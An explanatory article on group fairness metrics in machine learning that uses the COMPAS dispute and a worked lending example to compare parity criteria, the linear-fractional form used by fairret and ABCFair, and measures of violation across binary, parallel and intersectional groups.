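# Fairness as equality of output statistics between groups: choosing a statistic for a task, and what the choice leaves out

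## Group fairness and the idea of equalising a statistic

Group fairness is a family of standards for automated decisions about people. Each standard requires a model to produce the same value of a particular statistic for every group, such as the share of applicants it approves or the share it wrongly rejects. The groups differ in a sensitive feature, an attribute such as sex, ethnicity or age for which people may face discrimination. Machine-learning researchers took up these standards in the 2010s, as lenders, employers and courts came to rely on statistical predictions. They have since proposed many standards, and these conflict often enough that anyone applying the approach has to choose among them.

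### Predictions, outcomes and groups

Most of this research concerns binary classification, the task of sorting cases into two classes. A lender, for instance, wants to use an applicant's income, employment and past credit (the features) to predict whether the applicant will repay a loan. A developer trains a model on past cases whose features and outcomes are known, and for each new applicant the model outputs 1 (the positive class) or 0 (the negative class). "Positive" is only a name for the class coded as 1. A positive prediction is good for a loan applicant, but in criminal justice it usually means the person is predicted to be arrested again.

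Any fairness statistic that uses recorded outcomes inherits the flaws in those records. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) describe two in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, a catalogue of fairness definitions and the assumptions behind them. First, outcomes may be missing. A lender learns about repayment only from people who got a loan, so it has no outcome for anyone it turned away. Second, the records may measure the wrong thing. Courts care about new crimes, but the data show new arrests. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that group will look more criminal in the data than it is.

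A group's base rate is the share of its members whose recorded outcome is positive. If 80 of 100 women and 70 of 100 men repay their loans, the base rates are 80 and 70 percent. Base rates describe the people and the records, so adjusting the model will not change them.

The confusion matrix sorts cases into four cells by comparing each prediction with the outcome. A true positive is a prediction of 1 with an outcome of 1, and a false positive is a prediction of 1 with an outcome of 0. A false negative is a prediction of 0 with an outcome of 1, and a true negative is a prediction of 0 with an outcome of 0. Nearly all the statistics in this field divide one cell, or a sum of cells, by some total, and the choice of total matters. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of people whose outcome was 0, which gives the share of those people whom the model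 got wrong. Precision is the number of true positives divided by the number of people for whom the model predicted 1, which gives the share of positive predictions that were right.

Many models output a probability between 0 and 1, which someone turns into a yes-or-no decision by setting a threshold, such as approving everyone at 0.5 or above. Researchers call the probability a soft score and the yes-or-no output a hard decision. Groups can be equal on one and very unequal on the other. Suppose every woman who applies for a loan scores 0.45, while half of the men score 0.9 and the other half score 0. The average score is 0.45 for both sexes, but with a threshold of 0.5 the lender approves half of the men and none of the women. In their paper on *fairret*, a software framework for training models under fairness constraints, Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023) treat a statistic computed on soft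 scores as only an approximation, because researchers wrote the usual fairness criteria for hard decisions.

### The COMPAS dispute

A dispute over a risk score used in Florida made the choice of statistic a public issue. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool then sold by Northpointe, rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Broward County used it mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

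A companion article, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, gives the evidence. The reporters obtained the scores through a public records request and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated any score of 5 or more, which is above the "low" band, as a flag for higher risk. A "positive" prediction is therefore a flag, and a "positive" outcome is a new arrest.

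| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag, new arrest (true positives) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flag, no new arrest (false positives) | 805 | 349 |
| No flag, new arrest (false negatives) | 532 | 461 |
| No flag, no new arrest (true negatives) | 990 | 1,139 |
| All defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (share with a new arrest) | 51% | 39% |

ProPublica compared COMPAS's error rates for Black and white defendants. Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 805, or 45 percent. Of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest, it had flagged 349, or 23 percent. The opposite mistake was more common for white defendants: 48 percent of those who did have a new arrest had received a low score, against 28 percent of Black defendants. When the reporters used a stricter threshold, counting only scores of 8 and above as a flag, the false positive rate for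 Black defendants was still higher, at triple the rate for white defendants instead of about double.

Northpointe replied with a 37-page critique that compared precision, the share of flagged defendants who had a new arrest. It was 63 percent for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59 percent for white defendants (505 of 854). Flagged defendants in both groups were about equally likely to have a new arrest, so the company called its tool unbiased. One argument for comparing precision, as Mitchell and colleagues relate it, is that the person making the decision knows only the prediction and not what will happen afterwards, so it makes sense to group people by the prediction. They link error rates to the opposite viewpoint, that of the people being assessed, who would want the same treatment as others who go on to behave as they do.

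The two sides disagreed mainly about which statistics to compare, not about the numbers themselves. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* noted that the company was describing predictive values while the reporters had compared true and false positive rates. In its general reply, ProPublica quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that a score of this kind might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. Each side was right about its own statistic, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also concludes in retelling the dispute ten years later. Northpointe could not have satisfied everyone with a better formula, because where base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no tool can equalise precision and both error rates at once, except in degenerate cases.

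ProPublica's data had a flaw that neither it nor Northpointe noticed. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had dropped people screened after 1 April 2014 if they had no new arrest, since two years had not yet passed, but had kept those who did have one. The file therefore contained 998 too many reoffenders. Without them, the base rates fall to 43 percent for Black and 30 percent for white defendants, and precision falls to 55 and 49 percent. The false positive rates do not change, because they are calculated only from people with no new arrest. ProPublica's main finding therefore stands, but the gap in precision grows from four points to six, which slightly weakens the near-equality that Northpointe relied on.

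None of these statistics was new in 2016. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace them to the years after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, when psychologists asked whether school and employment tests discriminated against Black candidates. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that a fair test should select the same share of each group's candidates who would succeed. That year Linn also set out equal precision as a criterion, without endorsing it. The work had largely stopped by the end of the decade, because the field had several competing criteria and no clear account of when to prefer one over another.

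### A definition, a freedom and a procedure

One option is to let the task decide which statistic to equalise, rather than search for a single right one. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) do this in *ABCFair*, a benchmark for comparing mitigation methods, which alter the training data, the training itself or the finished model's output to bring groups closer together. *ABCFair* defines fairness as "parity between simple statistics computed over the output". Practitioners choose the statistic that suits the real circumstances of their task, then take the best-performing method among those that reach the level of parity they want. The definition, the free choice of statistic and the selection procedure are separate proposals, and it is possible to accept one and reject another.

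Buyl and colleagues, on whose framework ABCFair draws, define a model as fair if a chosen statistic has the same value for every group as for the whole population. This definition leaves the choice of statistic open. Choosing the share of positive decisions gives demographic parity, under which each group gets positive decisions equally often, while choosing precision gives the standard that Northpointe defended. Part of the definition's appeal is that such measures are fairly easy to compute once the sensitive features are on file, as Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) note in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*. They add that these measures are more common in deployed systems than measures of fairness between individuals. Whatever the statistic, the definition requires equality between groups. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) describes equality-based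 criteria as the most common kind in the literature but also lists others, including a rule inspired by the philosopher John Rawls that judges a system by how the worst-off group fares. Under that rule, a gap between groups could be acceptable if closing it would leave the worst-off group with less.

ABCFair leaves the choice of statistic open, unlike both sides of the COMPAS dispute. In their central claims, ProPublica and Northpointe each took fairness to be the equality of some statistic across races, and each treated its own statistic as the right one. On the ABCFair view, a court might have good reason to equalise false positive rates, while a hospital worried about missed diagnoses equalises a different statistic. The choice is important because, as Benítez-Peña and colleagues put it, the metric determines what "fairness" means in practice. However, *Empowering Affected Individuals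 to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) reports that practitioners have few clear guidelines for choosing, that legal requirements or an organisation's habits often determine the metric, and that practitioners commonly apply one metric to several sensitive features.

The selection procedure picks the best-performing method among those whose violation, a number for the distance from parity, is within a set limit. Suppose a lender sets the limit at 0.10. Its uncorrected model is right in 82 percent of cases with a violation of 0.30. One mitigation method gives 81 percent and 0.08, and another gives 79 percent and 0.02. The procedure rules out the uncorrected model and picks the method with 81 percent, even though the other is much closer to parity, because it treats every violation within the limit as fair enough. The practitioner therefore has to choose a limit as well as a statistic, and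 the two choices matter equally. Defrance and colleagues give little guidance in ABCFair on setting the limit, and they describe the limits in their own tables as arbitrary. The result also depends on the type of output. They measure performance by accuracy for hard decisions and, for soft scores, by how reliably the model ranks positive cases above negative ones. They test both because in high-stakes settings an official may consult the score before deciding.

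*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a simpler standard practice, which is to select a metric, compute it once on a test set and compare the result with a fixed threshold. This audits one model, whereas ABCFair's procedure chooses among several methods, but both share a weakness that Ferrara stresses. The statistic varies widely by chance in a small group, so a fixed threshold can raise a false alarm there, and the same threshold can miss a real disparity in a large group.

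Some researchers define fairness without starting from a handful of group statistics. Fairness between similar individuals requires similar predictions for people who are alike in the respects that matter for the decision, whatever their groups. Causal fairness concerns whether the sensitive feature itself influenced the decision. Its best-known form requires that a person's prediction would have been the same if their sensitive feature had been different. Multicalibration requires, at every score, the share of people who turn out positive to approximately match that score within each of a large collection of overlapping groups. For example, among people in a group who score 0.7, about 70 percent should turn out positive. Defrance and colleagues left the comparison with causal fairness and multicalibration to future work.

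## The statistics and the criteria they define

ProPublica and Northpointe argued over a few statistics, but a practitioner who follows ABCFair and chooses one has more to choose from. These statistics are easy to confuse, so a small example with invented numbers helps to distinguish them.

### A lending example

A lender's model decides on 200 loan applications, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. A positive prediction is an approval, and a positive outcome is repayment. The example assumes we know whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which no real lender does.

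| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repays (true positives) | 48 | 32 |
| Rejected, would have repaid (false negatives) | 12 | 8 |
| Approved, defaults (false positives) | 12 | 18 |
| Rejected, would have defaulted (true negatives) | 28 | 42 |
| Base rate (share who repay) | 60% | 40% |

The next table defines eight criteria. In the formulas, $f$ is the model's decision (1 for approval), $Y$ is the outcome (1 for repayment) and $S$ is the group. $P(f=1 \mid S=k)$ is the share approved among members of group $k$, so the vertical bar can be read as "among". A model satisfies a criterion when the figures for the two groups match.

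| Criterion | Question | Statistic | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | How often does the model approve members of the group? | $P(f=1 \mid S=k)$ | 60/100 = 60% | 50/100 = 50% |
| Equal opportunity | What share of repayers does it approve? | $P(f=1 \mid Y=1, S=k)$ | 48/60 = 80% | 32/40 = 80% |
| False positive parity | What share of defaulters does it approve? | $P(f=1 \mid Y=0, S=k)$ | 12/40 = 30% | 18/60 = 30% |
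| Equalized odds | What share of repayers, and what share of defaulters, does it approve? | Both of the previous two | 80% and 30% | 80% and 30% |
| Predictive parity | What share of approved applicants repay? | $P(Y=1 \mid f=1, S=k)$ | 48/60 = 80% | 32/50 = 64% |
| False omission parity | What share of rejected applicants would have repaid? | $P(Y=1 \mid f=0, S=k)$ | 12/40 = 30% | 8/50 = 16% |
| Accuracy parity | How often is the model right? | $P(f=Y \mid S=k)$ | 76/100 = 76% | 74/100 = 74% |
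| Treatment equality | How many repayers does it reject for each defaulter it approves? | False negatives / false positives | 12/12 = 1.00 | 8/18 = 0.44 |

The model satisfies equal opportunity and false positive parity, and therefore equalized odds. It fails the other five criteria, though a lender might consider the two-point gap in accuracy negligible. Group B's lower approval rate suggests that the model is harder on B, but rejected members of group A would have repaid almost twice as often as rejected members of group B, which suggests that it is too strict with A. Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, applied the most prominent definitions to a single case study and also found that the same case can be fair by some definitions and unfair by others.

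The two groups have the same error rates but different precision because their base rates differ. In both groups the model approves 80 percent of repayers and 30 percent of defaulters. Group B has fewer repayers and more defaulters, so defaulters make up a larger share of its approvals.

### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Researchers, including Benítez-Peña and colleagues, commonly sort group criteria into three families. Each family is based on the condition that two variables are statistically independent (⊥), meaning that knowing one gives no information about the other.

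The independence family of criteria requires $f \perp S$, meaning that a person's group gives no information about the decision. For yes-or-no decisions, this is the same as demographic parity. The condition does not involve the outcome $Y$, so a model can satisfy it while serving one group badly. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) gives the example of an employer who selects equal proportions of men and women, but chooses the men carefully and the women at random.

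A related criterion, conditional demographic parity, compares approval rates only among people who are alike in some respect that may legitimately affect the decision. If $E$ stands for that respect, the statistic is $P(f=1 \mid E=e, S=k)$, and it must match across groups for every value $e$. Suppose 80 members of group A and 60 members of group B have steady jobs, and the model approves 70 percent of applicants with a steady job and 20 percent of those without one, whatever their group. That makes 56 + 4 = 60 approvals in group A and 42 + 8 = 50 in group B, the same totals as before. The model satisfies conditional demographic parity but still fails the plain version.

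The criterion requires equality for every value, so a model fails if even one stratum is unequal. In a hiring example from Makhlouf and colleagues, the model treats the best-qualified man and woman alike, but among applicants with less education and experience it selects both men and only one of the two women. They also warn that a decision maker can game this criterion, because the result depends heavily on which respects count as legitimate.

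Separation, $f \perp S \mid Y$, requires the decision to be independent of group among people with the same outcome. For yes-or-no decisions this is equalized odds, which combines two criteria, equal opportunity for repayers and false positive parity for defaulters. Checking only one can miss a large disparity in the other. Makhlouf and colleagues construct a hiring model that satisfies equal opportunity because it selects one of two qualified women and one of two qualified men. The same model selects 94 of the 95 unqualified men and rejects the only unqualified woman.

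Sufficiency is the condition $Y \perp S \mid f$, which means that among people who received the same decision, group gives no information about the outcome. It swaps the roles that the decision and the outcome have in separation. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, makes the same swap between event and condition to obtain precision from the true positive rate. In group B, both rates have the same numerator, the 32 people who are approved and repay. The true positive rate divides it by the 40 who repay, and precision divides it by the 50 whom the model approves.

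For yes-or-no decisions, sufficiency also has two parts: predictive parity for approvals and false omission parity for rejections. Benítez-Peña and colleagues present predictive parity as a way to put sufficiency into practice, but it covers only approvals. A model could satisfy predictive parity while its rejections were wrong far more often in one group than in the other.

Accuracy parity falls outside all three families because it counts both kinds of mistake together. In an example from Makhlouf and colleagues, a model is right about five of eight women and five of eight men. It satisfies accuracy parity even though its only mistakes are rejecting three qualified women and making offers to three unqualified men.

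They also state, as a proposition, that equalized odds guarantees equal accuracy. The lending model is a counterexample, since it satisfies equalized odds with accuracies of 76 and 74 percent. A group's accuracy is a weighted average of how well the model recognises repayers (80 percent here) and how well it recognises defaulters (70 percent), and the weights come from the base rate:

- Group A: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.76
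- Group B: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.74

The model recognises repayers better than defaulters, so it is more accurate on the group with more repayers. Under equalized odds, accuracy is equal across groups only if their base rates match or the model recognises repayers and defaulters equally well. The proposition makes the same claim for sufficiency, where it can fail when approval rates differ.

Treatment equality is also outside the families. It requires the ratio of false negatives to false positives to be the same in each group, regardless of how many mistakes there are, so a model with one mistake of each kind in group A and 30 of each kind in group B would satisfy it. The statistic is a ratio of two counts, not a probability, so it can exceed 1. It is undefined for a group without false positives.

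### Names that clash

Mitchell and colleagues criticize the field's "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation", and the worst example is probably "predictive equality". Makhlouf and colleagues use the term for false positive parity, which the lending model satisfies. Defrance and De Bie (2023), who study which criteria can hold together, use it for false omission parity, which the lending model fails. In the *fairret* paper, written with Buyl the same year, they use it as another name for false positive parity.

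Other names cause milder trouble:

- Demographic parity also goes by "statistical parity", "equal acceptance rate" and even "group fairness", which is the usual name for the whole approach.
- Equalized odds appears as "error rate balance" and "disparate mistreatment".
- False omission parity appears in Makhlouf and colleagues as "negative predictive parity". The two are equivalent, because the share of rejections that are right is one minus the share that are wrong.
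- "Treatment parity" has nothing to do with treatment equality. It is a name for leaving the sensitive feature out of the model.

Formulas can mislead too. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe predictive parity correctly in words, but their formula is $P(f=1 \mid Y=1, S=k)$, the true positive rate. A developer who copied it would find 80 percent in both lending groups and report a pass, even though precision is 80 percent in one group and 64 percent in the other. When reporting one of these criteria, it helps to give the denominator along with the name.

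### The linear-fractional form

These criteria look like a miscellany, but their statistics share an algebraic form. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, used this to build one training algorithm for a wide range of criteria, where earlier researchers had mostly tailored an algorithm to each. Buyl and colleagues later adopted a simpler version for fairret:

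$$\gamma(k; f) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[S_k(\alpha_0(X,Y) + f(X)\,\beta_0(X,Y))]}{\mathbb{E}[S_k(\alpha_1(X,Y) + f(X)\,\beta_1(X,Y))]}$$

Here $\gamma(k; f)$ is the statistic for group $k$ under model $f$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all applicants. $S_k$ is 1 for members of group $k$ and 0 for everyone else, so only that group contributes. $X$ is an applicant's features, and $f(X)$ is the decision. The four functions $\alpha_0$, $\beta_0$, $\alpha_1$ and $\beta_1$ define the statistic. They may depend on the features and the outcome, but not on the group or the model. The α terms apply whatever the decision, while the β terms apply only to people the model approves, because $f(X)$ is 0 for everyone else. The statistic is called linear-fractional because it is a ratio whose numerator and denominator are each linear in the model's output.

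Because $f$ and $Y$ are each 0 or 1, their products can be used to count people. For example, $fY$ is 1 for an approved applicant who repays and 0 for anyone else. Products like this can be used to derive the functions for any of the criteria.

Take accuracy parity. The model is right when it approves a repayer or rejects a defaulter, so the counter for a correct decision is $fY + (1-f)(1-Y)$. Multiplying out and collecting the terms that contain $f$ gives

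$$fY + (1-f)(1-Y) = (1-Y) + f(2Y-1).$$

In the numerator of accuracy, the term without $f$ is $\alpha_0 = 1-Y$ and the coefficient of $f$ is $\beta_0 = 2Y-1$. Accuracy divides by the number of people in the group, so $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\beta_1 = 0$. For group A, the numerator is the 40 defaulters plus the 48 approved repayers minus the 12 approved defaulters, which gives 76 out of 100. For group B, it is 60 + 32 − 18 = 74.

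The statistic for false omission parity is the number of rejected repayers divided by the number of rejected applicants. The counter for a rejected repayer is $(1-f)Y = Y - fY$, so $\alpha_0 = Y$ and $\beta_0 = -Y$. The counter for a rejected applicant is $1-f$, so $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\beta_1 = -1$. For group A the statistic is (60 − 48)/(100 − 60) = 12/40, or 30 percent, and for group B it is (40 − 32)/(100 − 50) = 8/50, or 16 percent.

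Buyl and colleagues list the functions for eight criteria. In the conditional version, $\zeta(X)$ is 1 for people in the stratum of interest, such as those with steady jobs, and 0 for others.

| Criterion | $\alpha_0$ | $\beta_0$ | $\alpha_1$ | $\beta_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional demographic parity | 0 | $\zeta(X)$ | $\zeta(X)$ | 0 |
| Equal opportunity | 0 | $Y$ | $Y$ | 0 |
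| False positive parity | 0 | $1-Y$ | $1-Y$ | 0 |
| Accuracy parity | $1-Y$ | $2Y-1$ | 1 | 0 |
| Predictive parity | 0 | $Y$ | 0 | 1 |
| False omission parity | $Y$ | $-Y$ | 1 | $-1$ |
| Treatment equality | $Y$ | $-Y$ | 0 | $1-Y$ |

The last column separates two kinds of statistic. Where $\beta_1$ is 0, the denominator does not depend on the model. For instance, group A has 60 repayers whatever the lender decides. Buyl and colleagues call such a statistic linear. In the bottom three rows, the denominator changes with the model's decisions, which makes parity on these statistics harder to enforce during training.

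The original version by Celis and colleagues uses the same Greek letters differently, with α for the numerator and β for the denominator. It builds statistics from approval rates within parts of a group, and each group has its own coefficients. For accuracy, these coefficients come from the base rate, so group A's accuracy is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.76, and group B's is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.74. In fairret, the functions are the same for everyone, and the base rates enter only through the averages. The original allows a statistic that weights mistakes more heavily in one group, which fairret does not. But it is narrower in that it considers only conditional probabilities, which excludes treatment equality.

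The fairret definition compares each group with the whole population, while most surveys compare the groups with one another. Buyl and colleagues prove that, because the same functions are applied to every group, the two tests agree when each person belongs to exactly one group. For example, if precision is 70 percent in every group, then 70 percent of the approved applicants in each group repay, so 70 percent of all approved applicants repay. Comparing with the whole population also works for a feature such as age in years, where there may be no second group to compare with.

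Celis and colleagues list eleven statistics that fit their form, but these yield only seven criteria, because eight of them are four pairs of complements. The true positive rate and the false negative rate, for example, always add up to 1, so if one is equal across groups, the other is too. (The two can still give different figures for the size of a violation.)

### Writing a new statistic

A practitioner can also use a statistic outside the eight published criteria above. For example, Defrance and colleagues include the F1-score in ABCFair. The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate. It equals twice the number of true positives divided by the number of approvals plus the number of repayers. Each person contributes $2fY$ to the numerator and $f + Y$ to the denominator, so $\alpha_0 = 0$, $\beta_0 = 2Y$, $\alpha_1 = Y$ and $\beta_1 = 1$. In the lending example,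 the score is 96/120 = 80 percent for group A and 64/90 = 71 percent for group B.

The functions can also do more than count. Suppose the lender earns $200 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $300 on each default. Its average profit per approved loan has $\alpha_0 = 0$, $\beta_0 = 200Y - 300(1-Y)$, $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\beta_1 = 1$. The average is $100 in group A and $20 in group B. This statistic fits the form as well as any other, though few applicants would regard equal profit per loan as fairness. The form determines whether a framework like fairret can handle a statistic, but equalising that statistic needs a separate justification.

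### What does not fit

Equalized odds requires two equalities, so it does not fit as a single statistic. Buyl and colleagues treat it as a combination of equal opportunity and false positive parity. Benítez-Peña and colleagues reduce it to one number, the average of the two signed gaps between groups, and require this average to be close to zero. But gaps with opposite signs can cancel. If a model had true positive rates of 80 and 70 percent for the two groups and false positive rates of 20 and 30 percent, the gaps would be plus 10 and minus 10 points, and the average would be zero even though neither equality holds.

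Calibration at every score does not fit this form either. A linear-fractional statistic gives one number per group, whereas calibration sets a condition at each score, and a model may output thousands of different scores. Calibration also requires the share of people who repay at each score to match that score, so equal shares in both groups are not enough.

Celis and colleagues note that some papers describe predictive parity as being "well-calibrated". However, decisions based on calibrated scores can fail predictive parity. Suppose the lending model gives a score of 0.80 to each member of group A whom it approves and 0.30 to each one it rejects. In group B the scores are 0.64 and 0.16, and the threshold is 0.5 for everyone. These scores are calibrated in both groups, because the share who repay at each score equals that score. The decisions are the same as before, so they fail both predictive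 parity and false omission parity. The threshold turns both 0.80 and 0.64 into approvals, so precision is 0.80 in group A and 0.64 in group B.

Equality of AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not fit for another reason. A linear-fractional statistic adds up contributions from one person at a time, so it cannot express AUROC, which depends on comparisons between two people's scores. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. *Classification* explains that the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Group A has 60 repayers and 40 defaulters, which makes 2,400 pairs. With the scores above, the repayer scores higher in 1,344 pairs and the two tie in 912. Counting ties as half gives 1,800 out of 2,400, or 75 percent, and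 the figure for group B is also 75 percent.

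## Measuring how far a model is from parity

Few models reach exact parity, so a practitioner who has chosen a statistic also needs to measure how far apart the groups are. Several formulas are common, and they can rank the same gaps in opposite orders. The result also depends on how the practitioner divides people into groups, whether the model outputs decisions or scores, and how many people the test data cover.

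### Differences, ratios and relative deviations

The simplest measure is the difference between two groups' values. In the lending example the approval rates are 60 and 50 percent, a difference of 10 percentage points. A ratio divides one rate by the other, which gives 0.83 with the smaller rate on top, and a ratio of 1 means parity. ABCFair takes a third measure from fairret. It compares each group with the whole population and keeps the largest relative deviation:

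$$\max_k \left| \frac{\gamma(k;f)}{\overline{\gamma}(f)} - 1 \right|$$

Here $\gamma(k;f)$ is the statistic for group $k$, and $\overline{\gamma}(f)$ is the same statistic for all applicants together. The lender approves 110 of 200 applicants, so the overall approval rate is 55 percent. Group A's rate is 1.09 times the overall rate and group B's is 0.91 times, so the violation is 0.09. Of the 110 approved applicants, 80 repay, so the overall precision is 72.7 percent. Group A's precision is 1.10 times the overall figure and group B's is 0.88 times, so the violation is 0.12.

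| Criterion | Group A | Group B | Overall | Difference | Ratio | Largest relative deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 60% | 50% | 55% | 10 points | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Predictive parity | 80% | 64% | 73% | 16 points | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| False omission parity | 30% | 16% | 22% | 14 points | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy parity | 76% | 74% | 75% | 2 points | 0.97 | 0.01 |

Measured by the difference, the model is further from predictive parity (16 points) than from false omission parity (14 points). The other two measures reverse that order because 14 points is a much larger share of 22 percent than 16 points is of 73 percent.

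Buyl and colleagues divide by the overall value so that a model cannot improve its result by scaling every group's statistic down. A lender that cut its approval rates from 60 and 50 percent to 6 and 5 percent would shrink the difference from 10 points to 1, though members of group A would still be 1.2 times as likely as members of group B to get a loan. The relative deviation would stay at 0.09. If the overall value is zero, they use the group's own value without dividing.

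Unlike the difference and the ratio, this measure depends on the sizes of the groups. If group A has 1,000 applicants and group B has 100, with each group's approval rate unchanged, the overall rate moves to 59 percent and the violation rises from 0.09 to 0.15. The measure is also asymmetric, since a group at twice the overall rate has a deviation of 1, while a group at half the overall rate has a deviation of only 0.5.

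The relative deviation does not show which group is worse off. A ratio does, if the order of the groups is fixed and the reader knows what the model predicts. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), an evaluation across eight domains, gives the example of a model that predicts who will pass the bar exam, where a low ratio is bad for minority applicants. If the model predicted loan default instead, a high ratio would be bad for them. Some researchers avoid the question of direction by using the p-rule, which *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) defines as the smaller of the two possible ratios.

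Ratios have a more serious ambiguity, because they depend on which outcome is counted. Suppose a bank's fraud filter blocks 2 percent of one group's payments and 1 percent of another's. The ratio of the blocked shares is 0.5, which looks like a severe disparity. The filter lets through 98 and 99 percent, and the ratio of those shares is 0.99, which looks like near-perfect parity. Under the four-fifths rule, a legal rule of thumb that sets the line at 0.8, the filter fails on the first ratio and passes on the second. The relative deviation has the same problem. For groups of equal size, it is 0.33 for blocked payments and 0.005 for the rest. The difference between the groups is 1 percentage point for both outcomes.

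The software toolkit *AI Fairness 360* (2018) defines both the difference and the ratio on the favourable outcome, so the user has to declare which outcome that is (for COMPAS, not reoffending). This convention matters most when one outcome is rare. In ProPublica's COMPAS data both outcomes are common, and the ratio between Black and white defendants is similar for each, at 0.59 for being flagged and 0.63 for not being flagged.

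*A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) recommends differences over ratios, because ratios are easy to misread and grow very fast when positive outcomes are rare. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) also warns that a small change in the rates can change a ratio a lot. But a difference treats adverse outcome rates of 2 and 1 percent the same as rates of 51 and 50 percent. The gap is 100 people in every 10,000 in both cases, though one group faces double the risk only in the first. This is a reason to use the difference when the concern is the number of people affected, and a ratio of the adverse rates when the concern is relative risk.

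With more than two groups, measuring parity also requires choosing how to combine the groups' values into one number. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) lists summaries already in use, including the gap between the highest and lowest group, the largest deviation from the average and the mean absolute deviation. It adds the variance across groups, which Lum, Zhang and Bower had not found in use for this purpose. Suppose one model approves 50 percent of people in each of four groups and 30 percent in a fifth, while another approves 50, 45, 40, 35 and 30 percent. The gap between highest and lowest is 20 points for both. The largest deviation from the average is 16 points for the first model and 10 for the second, because the first model's approval rate for one group is far below its rate for the other four.

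### Binary, parallel and intersectional groups

Defrance and colleagues distinguish three ways of forming groups from sensitive features. The binary format compares an advantaged group with a disadvantaged one, such as white applicants with everyone else. This can understate bias, because "everyone else" may combine people who fare well with people who fare very badly. The parallel format checks one feature at a time, comparing women with men and then Black with white applicants, and reports the largest violation. The intersectional format treats every combination of features, such as Black women, as its own group.

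The parallel violation can never exceed the intersectional one because, as Defrance and colleagues point out, the parallel figure aggregates the intersectional ones. In the lending example, suppose group A's 100 applicants are 20 women, of whom the lender approves 8, and 80 men, of whom it approves 52. The approval rates are 40 percent for women and 65 percent for men, and group A's rate is their average, weighted by the number of people: 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 65 = 60 percent. An average lies between the values that go into it, so the rate for either the women or the men must be at least as far from the overall rate as group A's is. Relative to the overall rate of 55 percent, the deviation is 0.09 for group A, 0.27 for its women and 0.18 for its men.

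The same holds for any linear-fractional statistic whose denominator is a count of people. Let a group $U$ consist of non-overlapping parts $j$, and let $N_j$ and $D_j$ be the numerator and denominator for part $j$. Then

$$\gamma(U) = \frac{\sum_j N_j}{\sum_j D_j} = \sum_j w_j\,\gamma(j), \qquad w_j = \frac{D_j}{\sum_i D_i}.$$

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. For approval rates they are shares of the group's members, for true positive rates shares of its repayers, and for precision shares of its approvals. (For a rate, a part with nobody in the denominator adds nothing and drops out.) Because the weights add up to 1,

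$$\left|\frac{\gamma(U)}{\overline{\gamma}} - 1\right| = \left|\sum_j w_j\left(\frac{\gamma(j)}{\overline{\gamma}} - 1\right)\right| \le \max_j \left|\frac{\gamma(j)}{\overline{\gamma}} - 1\right|.$$

The overall value $\overline{\gamma}$ is the same in both formats, since both cover the same people. Every group in the parallel format is a union of intersectional groups, so no parallel group can deviate from $\overline{\gamma}$ by more than the worst intersectional group does. A model that meets a limit for intersectional groups therefore meets it for parallel groups. The same argument applies to the binary format, which merges groups, and to the gap between the highest and lowest group.

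A model can satisfy parity by race and by sex separately, yet be as far from parity as possible across combinations of the two. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population split evenly by race and by sex, and a model that accepts all Black men, all white women and nobody else.

| Share accepted | Black | White | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
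| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Men and women receive positive predictions at the same rate, as do Black and white people, so the parallel violation is 0. The intersectional violation is 1, because everyone in two of the race-sex groups receives a positive prediction and no one in the other two does. If outcomes are random and unrelated to race and sex, the model satisfies equal opportunity for each feature but violates it completely for combinations of the two. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations after applying standard learning methods to real datasets, so they can arise without anyone intending them.

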